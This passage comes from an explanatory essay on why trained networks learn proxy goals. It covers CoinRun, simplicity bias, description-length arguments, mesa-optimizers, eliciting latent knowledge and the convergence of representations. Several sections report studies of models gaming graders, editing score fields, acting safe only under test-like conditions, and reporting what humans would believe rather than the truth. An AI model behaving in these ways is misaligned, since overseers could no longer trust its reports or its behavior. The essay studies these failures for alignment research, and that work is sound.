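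Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests a different reason for these thresholds. Suppose training can stop at any behavior whose average reward is within ε of the maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the proxy fails in at most a fraction ε of levels, training can stop at an agent that always follows the proxy. Only the average matters in this theorem, so adding more levels in the same proportions wouldn't rule this agent out. In a two-part code, by contrast, each mistake adds to the total length, so with enough levels even very rare failures add more than the extra length of the intended rule.

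In one of their experiments, the standard training method kept generating new levels, so longer training also meant more data. Training for much longer made the agents in the dish task only slightly more robust. This looks more like a fixed threshold than a penalty that keeps adding up, although it is only one task. The two-part code also applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy, because an agent maximizes reward and has no labels to encode.

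Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that favor levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret wherever the proxy fails, so these methods show it more of those levels. In the corner task, they worked better than ordinary training and prevented misgeneralization when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner. The most advanced method, which was given the best possible reward for each level, worked even when only one level in 100,000 did. But when it had to estimate that reward in a harder task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. All of these methods also need a correct reward in the unusual levels, which developers of more capable systems may not be able to provide.

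### A simple feature that is sometimes wrong

Image classifiers also provide older evidence that networks can use only the simplest cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In one of the paper's datasets, every image had either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks learned to classify the images by the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their answers, even though one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

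Compression explains this easily, because a second feature adds length without removing any mistakes. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result about training itself. The true label depends on whether two inputs match (an XOR rule), but a simpler feature also predicts it. When the simpler feature is correlated with the label as strongly as possible, it eventually suppresses the XOR feature.

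Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to explain with this account. They made a dataset in which a simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each of several complex features always did. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features from the same amount of data and scored 100%.

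A rough count of bits suggests that a good compressor should have switched to a complex feature. The simple feature carried no information about the label in a tenth of the examples, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.1 bits per example, or 1,000 bits for every 10,000 examples. Each complex feature divided the data into seven alternating bands, which takes six cut points to describe, or 60 bits at ten bits each. It also requires a direction in the data, but so does the simple feature. The networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered them.

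A defender of the compression account can reply that 60 bits is the wrong figure, because a rule that is short to write down may still be hard for a network to learn. If a network effectively needs 10,000 bits to encode the banded rule, the rule would be worth using only with about 100,000 examples. A network could then learn the rule from a smaller dataset when nothing else was available, but still rely on the simple feature when both were present.

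### Predicting when a network changes features

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures length in roughly this way, using prequential coding. This method trains a network on a few examples, counts the bits the network needs to encode the next batch of labels, adds that batch to the training set, and repeats. At first the network predicts badly and needs many extra bits. The length of the rule is the total number of bits used beyond what the fully trained network would need, so a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples.

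They tested the account on colored handwritten digits that a network had to classify as below 5 or not. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right label, and its color did so 75% of the time. Color was easier to learn, so the theory predicted that networks would use color when trained on little data and shape when trained on more.

In the other version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. Color alone did not predict the label, but a strip of pixels at the edge of the image indicated which label each color stood for. A network that memorized what each of the 100 possible strips meant could get every label right. The theory predicted that a network would switch away from shape once there were enough data to make memorizing the strips worthwhile.

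In both versions, the networks switched features at close to the predicted dataset sizes. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations Marty and colleagues tried. Increasing the number of strips delayed the switch away from shape, as expected. The networks switched gradually, though, and used some of both features near the switching point.

The second version is a problem for the idea that more data always makes a model safer. If shape is the feature that still works in new environments, the network is most reliable with a moderate amount of data. With more data, it learns a complicated rule that fits the training environments better but may fail elsewhere.

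These results are good evidence that one can predict which feature a small network will use. They are weaker evidence that networks prefer short programs, because the description lengths come from training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The experiment may mostly show that a network combines features according to how quickly it learns each one alone. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) similarly assumes that shortcuts take much less optimization effort and concludes that language models favor them, an argument that doesn't need description length. Marty and colleagues also tested only small networks with two hidden layers, using features that were easy to separate.

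Pretraining on varied data might reduce the number of additional bits a model later needs to represent complex rules. If a model already had the concepts for the intended rule in the earlier example and needed only 100 more bits to use them, the threshold would fall from 61,000 examples to about 620. This is encouraging for language models, which learn many concepts before they are trained to behave well. But pretraining could also reduce the bits needed for complicated proxies.

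### Small weights and short programs

Marty and colleagues' lengths depend on the network and how it learns. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects an ordinary part of training to the length of actual programs. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat proves that, for a certain type of network, finding the smallest weights that compute a function is closely related to finding the shortest program for it:

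$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

θ stands for the weights, which must be multiples of a fixed step δ. The left side is the sum of the weights' sizes, measured in units of δ and each raised to a power *p* of at least 1. *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for *f*, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K*(*f*) grows.

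The logarithm is there because a nonzero weight stores information mainly through its position. Specifying one of *n* positions takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so *n* nonzero weights can hold about *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. A million-bit program should therefore need about 50,000 of the smallest possible weights.

The theorem applies to networks that apply the same layers in a loop and have unlimited memory, so they can run any program. Most standard networks don't work like this, although a language model that writes out its reasoning does something similar. The formula may also be far off at realistic sizes. In the construction Musat uses for his proof, storing a million bits takes about 375,000 nonzero weights rather than the 50,000 the formula gives, and storing a trillion bits still takes more than twice as many as the formula gives.

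Musat also shows that training with weight decay could compress about as well as the best two-part code if the decay has the right strength and training finds the best possible solution. The theorem doesn't cover the path SGD takes or whether it reaches that solution. Random weights don't give the same result in Musat's looped networks, although researchers have measured a simplicity bias in small ordinary networks with random weights. As the looped networks grow, either random weights almost never produce a network with small weights, or nearly all the networks produce no output.

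A further difficulty in predicting goals is that "about as well" means only that the ratio of the two description lengths approaches 1. Two long descriptions can have a ratio near 1 and still differ by many bits. A 1% difference on a million-bit description is 10,000 bits, twice the gap between the shortcut and the intended rule in the earlier example. So even a perfectly trained network of this type could learn either the shortcut or the intended rule.

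### Guarantees that stop at the training distribution

Description length also gives a mathematical guarantee about new examples. A rule that is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases has a chance of (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> of getting *n* random examples right by luck. There are relatively few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to pass. If we give each rule of *L* bits a share 2<sup>−*L*</sup> of a total failure probability δ (unrelated to Musat's δ), then every rule that makes no training errors satisfies

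$$e \le \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

except with probability δ. Musat derives a bound of this type in which *L* depends on the size of the weights, so a network with a huge number of weights can still have a useful guarantee if most of them are zero.

Language models don't predict their training text perfectly, so they need a looser version. On a loss scaled from 0 to 1, the average loss on new text exceeds the average loss on the training text by at most

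$$\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This version needs independent examples, so *n* counts documents rather than words. A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to write down. With a billion training documents, the limit is about 2.4, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. If someone could describe the same model in 160 million bits, the limit would fall to about 0.24. A useful guarantee for a large model therefore depends on finding a much shorter description of it.

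These bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so more compression can't extend them to data from a different distribution. Suppose both rules in the earlier example fit 61,000 training examples perfectly. With δ at 1%, the bound limits the intended rule's error to 5.7% and the shortcut's to 0.06%. The shortcut has a much lower bound, but it could still be wrong every time once the coin moves.

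### Shortcuts in language models

Recent experiments have also found proxies in language models, though they don't test whether description length is the cause. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, reports on models trained in four controlled environments. The models learned, for example, to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, or to change an exposed score field. In some cases their normal performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common.

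Changing the score field differs from running right in CoinRun because the reward itself is wrong and the shortcut can earn more reward than the intended work. If we extend the two-part code to this case, the intended rule is longer and predicts reward less accurately, so more training data of the same kind would make the proxy more likely. In the same experiments, some shortcuts became harder to remove once a model had learned them. A two-part code doesn't explain this by itself, because its total length doesn't depend on the order of the data.

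*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares reward-seeking to CoinRun, with the grader's approval as the proxy. In one example, a user asked a late training checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The paper also measures how far models side with the grader on a choice of coding style. The gap was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to exploit flaws in grading, although a second model changed much less. Varying the tasks won't expose this proxy if every task has a grader and the grader is always right.

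There is also evidence that varied training can help. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. A general rule useful in enough situations to justify its complexity would produce this pattern. But the rule could be to act well or to do what graders like, and better benchmark scores don't show which one the models learned.

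### If compression is the wrong account

Compression gives a clear reason to expect varied data to remove proxies. Each case where the proxy fails is an exception that lengthens its description, so with enough cases the intended rule must become the shorter description, provided the labels or rewards are correct. If networks don't work this way, that reason no longer applies. A network might memorize the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks did, or training might produce a proxy that works nearly all the time. Varied levels did fix the CoinRun agent, so developers would still have good reason to try them, but they couldn't assume that a small share of exceptions would be enough if they trained for long enough.

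As with the blue squares and red triangles, the warning that ambiguous training data may produce the wrong goal doesn't depend on compression. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this warning. For example, an agent trained on labels that are always correct might learn to predict either the correct label or what a human would say.

The idea that the simplest proxy is the one to worry about depends on compression, or on some other reason to expect simplicity. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may also learn a proxy because it offers more frequent feedback. In their game of keys and chests, only opening chests earned a reward, but chests were plentiful in training and the agent learned to collect keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it kept collecting ones it didn't need. As Redwood Research notes, reward-seeking could likewise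 spread because training reinforces it in many situations, whether or not compression favors it.

The CoinRun agent seems to have learned two proxies. The part of its network that chose actions kept the agent running right even after it had passed through the end wall. The critic, the part that estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, whether or not a coin was there. Both parts learned from the same levels and rewards, so a developer who worked out the simplest proxy and tested only for that one could easily have missed the other.

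## From compression to inner objectives, shared concepts and honest answers

Running right was a short rule for a narrow task, but a network that has to do well at a very wide range of tasks can't rely on one such rule. The shortest description of good behavior might then be something more general, such as a procedure for finding good actions or a compact model of the world. From this, some pessimists infer that advanced networks will contain explicit goals, or that they may learn to tell people what sounds right instead of what is true, while some optimists infer that networks will arrive at the same concepts as people.

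### Search as a short description of good behavior

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on internal structure rather than effects, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. SGD is an optimizer, and it could produce a network that is also an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer. That network's objective may differ from the one its developers used in training.

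They use a maze to show how compression could lead to search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trains on a single maze with 3,000 junctions and two choices at each. A list of the correct turns takes 3,000 bits. If a general route-finding program takes only 2,000 bits, a strong enough preference for short descriptions would favor the program. The network could then also solve mazes it hadn't trained on.

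However, the shortest general solution does not have to involve search. A person who enters a maze and keeps one hand on the right-hand wall will eventually reach an exit on the outer edge. This rule doesn't compare routes, and it is probably shorter than a program that searches for one. Compression favors any short rule that works, so the argument applies only to tasks where the shortest solution uses search.

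Hubinger and colleagues think varied environments provide such tasks. In their toy model, training has a budget of *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. The environment contains *N* situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its budget on tuning the network for each situation, or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that does *x* bits of search whenever it runs. The total optimization that each situation receives is

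$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If each bit of search takes 1,000 bits of training to build, search is a better use of training than tuning only when there are more than 1,000 situations.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a different policy. If 10,000 situations fall into 500 groups and one heuristic works for every situation in a group, then *N* is effectively 500 and tuning works better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

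They also give reasons to expect less search. Search takes time, so a bias toward fast networks would favor heuristics that training has worked out in advance. SGD may be unable to build a search procedure in small steps if a partial one is useless. Evolution had to specify brains indirectly through DNA, which put pressure on it to compress, whereas SGD sets every weight directly. In 2019, they expected many networks to be collections of tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. That reason is weaker for a model that writes a long chain of thought. Such a model can also save intermediate results, which they say favors search.

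### From compression to power

Abram Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) extends the worry to systems that don't search. Demski, an AI safety researcher, describes a continuum that runs from brute-force search to lookup tables. Calculus lies in between, because it can find the best value of a function directly, without trying out candidates. A system that worked this way could still keep its goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to decide what to do. Demski therefore suggests that an explicitly represented objective may matter more than search. The case for expecting a dangerous one has four links:

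1. Strong optimization on complex tasks produces compressed strategies.
2. An efficient way to compress many strategies is to store the objective they serve and work out the rest as needed.
3. A system with a stored objective pushes toward the same outcome in many different situations.
4. A system that does this is powerful, and so it is dangerous if the objective is wrong.

The evidence that optimization leads to compression is mixed. Description length predicted when Marty and colleagues' small networks would switch features, but Shah and colleagues' networks memorized exceptions that a short rule would have covered.

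Compression favors an explicit objective only if a planner plus a goal is shorter than the habits they replace. If a planner took 100,000 bits and each habit took 500, the planner would be shorter only if it replaced more than 200 habits. A general assistant may well need more than 200, but habits can share parts, which reduces their total length.

Studies of networks' internals bear on this link indirectly. If compression led every capable model to the same compact procedure, we might expect the models to reach decisions through similar processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that the similarity lay mostly in how they process inputs and did not extend to how they turn those inputs into decisions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also cites 2025 work by Smith and colleagues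 and by Kumar and colleagues, in which models agreed in function although their internal representations did not match.

These results are only weak evidence against a single shared procedure. Two networks could carry out the same search while encoding it differently, just as two programs in different languages can run the same algorithm. More direct evidence would come from finding a component that stores an objective and showing that changing it redirects the model's behavior across many unrelated tasks. Finding a planning circuit for one task would not be enough.

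Storing an objective also doesn't guarantee consistent behavior, because the objective may not control the rest of the system, as the CoinRun agent's two conflicting proxies suggest.

Consistency does not guarantee power, either. A thermostat pushes a room toward the same temperature from any starting point and can do almost nothing else. Steering is powerful only if it works in many kinds of situations and despite obstacles, which takes knowledge and skill as well as a stable goal.

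If networks are piecemeal collections of heuristics, much of the chain of argument no longer applies. Demski argues that there is little reason to expect a system without an explicit objective to be systematically misaligned, since learning one bad habit would not make it likely to learn others that serve the same end. This would remove the main reason to expect separate habits to combine into a long-term plan, making scheming much less likely.

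It would not make such a network safe. A commenter on Demski's post replied that a single value could be spread over a "cloud of interlocking heuristics" that behave much as if the value were stored in one place. A flawed reward could have a similar effect. If graders reward flattery on every kind of task, many separate habits may all lean toward flattery, and developers would have no single component to find and correct. Demski also points out that two systems that steer equally well toward a bad outcome are equally dangerous, whether or not one of them stores a goal.

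### A diamond that only looks safe

A network's outputs can mislead people about the information it contains, even if the network has no goal of its own. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes a proposed series of actions by the vault's machinery and predicts what a camera will show. Another program searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

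To predict the video accurately, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video.

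| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe (training) | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft (training) | "No" | "No" |
| Theft that no person could detect (later) | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters have the same training loss if the labels are correct. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

Better data are only a partial fix. A person could secretly operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct labels. This would expose a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would fail only when the theft relied on something no human understands, and no human can supply labels for such cases.

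### Which reporter is shorter

Since the labels can't separate the two reporters, the outcome depends on inductive bias. Both can use the predictor's internal results for free, so only the additional length matters, meaning the bits needed to specify a reporter for someone who already has the predictor. Roughly,

$$K(\text{simulator} \mid \text{predictor}) \approx K(\text{human model}) + K(\text{inference})$$

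$$K(\text{translator} \mid \text{predictor}) \approx \sum_{c} K(\text{how the predictor represents } c)$$

The sum runs over the human concepts *c* that the questions involve. A simulator must contain a whole model of how people understand the world and a way to draw conclusions from it. A translator needs only a dictionary, which can be very small if it answers a single type of question. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing complexity during training.

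The penalty can fail because a translator may become longer as the predictor becomes larger or stranger. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor represents solid objects, but if it represents only molecules, atoms or fields, the translator's definition of "person" could be enormous. Suppose a simulator takes a million bits. The penalty would favor a translator that takes 10,000 bits for a familiar predictor, but it would favor the simulator if an alien predictor needed a translator of ten million bits.

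The simulator might also get longer, because people can use AI assistants to improve their understanding, and it would then have to reproduce the beliefs of much better-informed observers. Nobody knows whether it would grow as fast as the translator. Christiano and colleagues also concede that their physics example can't continue forever, since the physical world has limited complexity.

Penalizing computation seems more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, so a translator might just look up the result, while a simulator has to work through the human model again. But if the training questions are easy, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and a translator for a predictor with ten trillion variables may need more. The penalty would favor honesty only if the training set contained problems so hard that reusing the predictor's work was the best shortcut.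 Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a dataset that achieves this, and they find this case more hopeful than the others they discuss.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. A simulator needs to know what the final video will show, whereas a translator could stop as soon as the predictor had worked out that the theft took place. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. The predictor could then work out what people will believe before it works out where the diamond is, so a dishonest reporter could answer sooner than an honest one.

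In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, along with counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One proposal was to penalize answers that jump when the predictor's state changes only slightly. For example, robbers might raise a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A simulator would switch from reporting a theft to reporting that all was well, while a translator would give the same answer throughout. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding "not" to one changes the state slightly but reverses the meaning, so the translator's honest answer would jump and be penalized.

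Another group of proposals would compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping only what is needed to answer questions. This could make matters worse, because the most efficient compression might store what people would believe and discard everything they wouldn't understand. A shorter code therefore wouldn't necessarily lead to more honest answers, though the center doubts that this compression is always practical to compute.

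Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. These counterexamples are therefore not forecasts, and a rejected method might still work for most real networks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has since proved that labels alone don't resolve the ambiguity, but the proof doesn't show which reporter SGD would find.

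The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues provides some evidence that training can make honesty depend on the audience. But it measured broken promises, not whether the model's answers matched its internal knowledge, so it is only a loose parallel to the human simulator.

If networks are piecemeal, description length may not decide between the reporters. Both would still have the same loss, so the original worry would remain, but without the main theoretical guide to which reporter training favors. Translation could also become harder, because one part of the predictor might represent the theft while another still represented the diamond as present, leaving it unclear what the model as a whole represented. Redundancy could help, since a fact stored in several places gives a reporter more chances to read it correctly. Christiano and colleagues think the messiness of real networks is more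 likely to make honest reporting harder than easier.

### When one agent's concepts must translate into another's

A predictor that represents the world only in terms of fields would be hard for a translator to handle. Such predictors may be rare if John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right. It holds that many different learning systems will learn much the same high-level concepts, because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. A capable AI would then have a concept of a diamond, and perhaps concepts of honesty and human welfare that developers could use to specify its goal.

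Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this in *Natural Latents* for two agents that make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose both agents observe *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. One has a concept *A* that can be worked out from either observation alone. The other has a concept *B* that explains the whole connection between the observations, so once *B* is known, *X*<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>. Then *B* must determine *A*. If *A* could still vary once *B* was known, the observations would have to vary together, because each one determines *A*. *X*<sub>1</sub> would then give further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>, which contradicts the condition on *B*.

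For example, suppose the same biased coin is flipped 1,000 times in each of two runs. Either run is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points, and the bias explains why the two runs have similar shares of heads. A concept that meets both conditions is a natural latent, and the bias approximately meets them. Any other agent whose concepts fully explain the similarity between the runs must have concepts that contain the bias in some form, even if the agent has never thought of it as one number. The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

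This is a serious answer to the worry that an AI's concepts might not correspond to ours, but it has limits. Humans and a superhuman predictor do not make the same predictions. Some concepts that matter for safety may also fail the theorem's conditions, since it is far from clear that one could tell from any single part of an outcome whether the outcome is good for people. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so a function that turns ten trillion variables into "the diamond is gone" could still be too long for training to find.

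### The Platonic hypothesis and its measurements

Researchers have looked for shared concepts by comparing networks directly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbors inside each model. The score is the share of neighbors that two models have in common. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

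They suggest three causes. Simplicity bias could push large models toward the same simple solutions. Training on more tasks would leave fewer representations that work for all of them, and larger models could come closer to whichever representation is best. Their mathematical argument relies on none of these. It considers learners that judge whether two observations tend to occur together, and shows that the best such learner has internal similarities equal to

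$$\log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where *c* is a constant. Two things that occur together twice as often as chance would predict get a value of log 2 before the constant is added. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for both, and so are the similarities. Real pictures and captions don't match so neatly. Huh and colleagues mention the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph.

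Their claim also combines several ideas. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that models share some structure from the claims that this structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it reflects the fundamental nature of reality. An argument for safety needs a further claim, that the shared structure includes the concepts people would use to describe good behavior.

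Most later disputes are about measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can look more alike for statistical reasons. Wider layers raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger et al. correct for this by shuffling the captions so they no longer match the pictures and recording how high the score gets by chance. If the real score is 0.30 and the chance threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

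After this correction, the correlation between the language model's capability and linear CKA, a common global measure, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances. For example, if three items are 1, 2 and 3 units from a fourth in one model and 1, 4 and 9 units away in another, both models rank them in the same order although the distances differ.

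Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbors agree closely. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so an item's nearest neighbor was often not very similar to it, and two models could agree because the collection contained no closer match. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of neighbors that vision and language models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so much higher scores were possible. Vision and language models agreed on broad categories but arranged the items within each category differently. Recent language models also did not continue the upward trend on reasoning benchmarks.

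Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they apply tests of different strength. Ten neighbors cover a much smaller region in a collection of millions than in one of a thousand, so at least part of the collapse comes from testing at a finer scale. They also find that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend, because the chance threshold for the best pair of layers can rise with model size. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, the trend kept its direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

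*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported global agreement between models in the spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues also examined this claim. Every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbor, and they found that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The tree therefore adds little evidence beyond the nearest neighbors themselves.

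Similarity between models need not come from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, language models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. This suggests that shared architecture accounts for much of the resemblance. But untrained networks may look alike only because they haven't learned any distinctions yet, so the result doesn't rule out that trained models share learned concepts.

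There is good evidence that vision and language models share broad categories, but much less that they share fine distinctions. Safety may depend on fine distinctions, such as whether someone consented freely or was manipulated into consenting. The models in these studies also learned from pictures and text that people made and selected. Their agreement is encouraging for systems trained in the same way, but weaker evidence about a system that learns mostly from its own experience.

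### Having a concept and being motivated by it

Even if the optimists are right that every capable model has a concept of honesty that matches ours, this would not make any of those models honest. As Carlsmith pointed out, a schemer needs the concept in order to fake honesty. "What people will believe" is also a natural concept, and learning it helps a model that deals with people. The convergence that makes a direct translator possible therefore also provides the concepts needed for a human simulator.

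Shared concepts would still help. The CoinRun agent may not have represented the coin, and a model's goal can't refer to something the model doesn't represent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that specifying the intended goal from scratch takes 5,000 bits, while "whatever the grader approves of" takes 300. If the model already has both concepts, pointing to them might take 30 and 20 bits respectively. The intended goal's disadvantage then falls from 4,700 bits to 10. In a two-part code, ten training cases could offset those 10 bits if the grader's approval predicted each correct label no better than a coin flip.

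However, developers would need to know the correct answers in those cases, and the grader would have to get them wrong. If developers can arrange this, for instance by giving a weak grader problems they have already solved, shared concepts make correction much easier. But they have no correct answers to use as labels when the model understands something that no person does, so the vault problem arises again.

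If networks turn out to be piecemeal, a model might have several partial concepts of honesty, each active in different situations. Developers who trained it to act on one of them could get good behavior in conversation but poor behavior when it writes code, for example. Networks might still converge somewhat, because shared data, many tasks and similar architectures can make them alike without any preference for short descriptions. But the optimistic argument would no longer justify expecting one clean concept of honesty that developers could identify once and rely on everywhere. They would have to check which concept the model was using in each kind of situation.

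## The lottery ticket hypothesis and harmful circuits at initialization

The arguments about compression concern what training builds. Some claims called the lottery ticket hypothesis raise the possibility that training instead mostly finds and strengthens parts of a network that already exist while its weights are random. If so, a harmful part might also exist before training starts. These claims are much stronger than the lottery ticket hypothesis that researchers have tested.

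### Pruning a network and starting again

Engineers have long known that they can often prune over 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. But if they train the same sparse network from new random weights, it usually learns more slowly and reaches lower accuracy. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that the original starting weights make the difference, and that a dense network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, can match the whole network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

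To state this exactly, let θ<sub>0</sub> be the starting weights and let *m* be a mask, a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. The full network reaches its lowest loss on held-back examples after *j* steps, with test accuracy *a*. The masked network starts from the surviving part of θ<sub>0</sub> and gets there after *j*′ steps, with accuracy *a*′. The hypothesis is that some mask satisfies

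$$j' \le j, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \lVert m \rVert_0 \ll |\theta|$$

The last condition means that the mask keeps only a small share of the weights. Frankle and Carbin call the surviving subnetwork a winning ticket, and they look for one as follows:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero, for example the smallest 20% in each layer.
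4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved values.
5. Train the smaller network, then repeat steps 3 and 4.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. The table shows the best results for four small image classifiers, each compared with its own unpruned version.

| Network and images | Weights | Fastest ticket | Most accurate ticket |
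|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet, MNIST digits | 266,000 | 21% of weights, 1.6 times as fast | 13.5% of weights, +0.3 points |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 8.8% of weights, 3.5 times as fast | 4.6% of weights, +3.4 points |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 9.2% of weights, 3.5 times as fast | 11.1% of weights, +3.5 points |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 15.1% of weights, 2.5 times as fast | 26.4% of weights, +3.3 points |

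As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random weights. Lenet then fell below its original accuracy with 21.1% of its weights left, whereas tickets with their original initial weights kept that accuracy until only 2.9% were left. The tickets' weights also moved further during training than the other weights did, so the tickets weren't already trained by chance at initialization.

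Winning tickets were harder to find in deeper networks. In VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, the procedure found none at the usual learning rate (the size of SGD's steps) until Frankle and Carbin gradually raised the rate to that level at the start of training. In ResNet-18 they also had to use a lower rate.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, without testing it, that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more candidate subsets. Their experiments don't establish this, since they tested only subnetworks obtained by training the full network, pruning it and resetting the remaining weights to their initial values.

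### Subnetworks that need no training

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights. According to the survey *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that masking an untrained network could give 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. Searching for better masks raised these to 95.3% and 65.4%. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) recounts that Ramanujan and colleagues then found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

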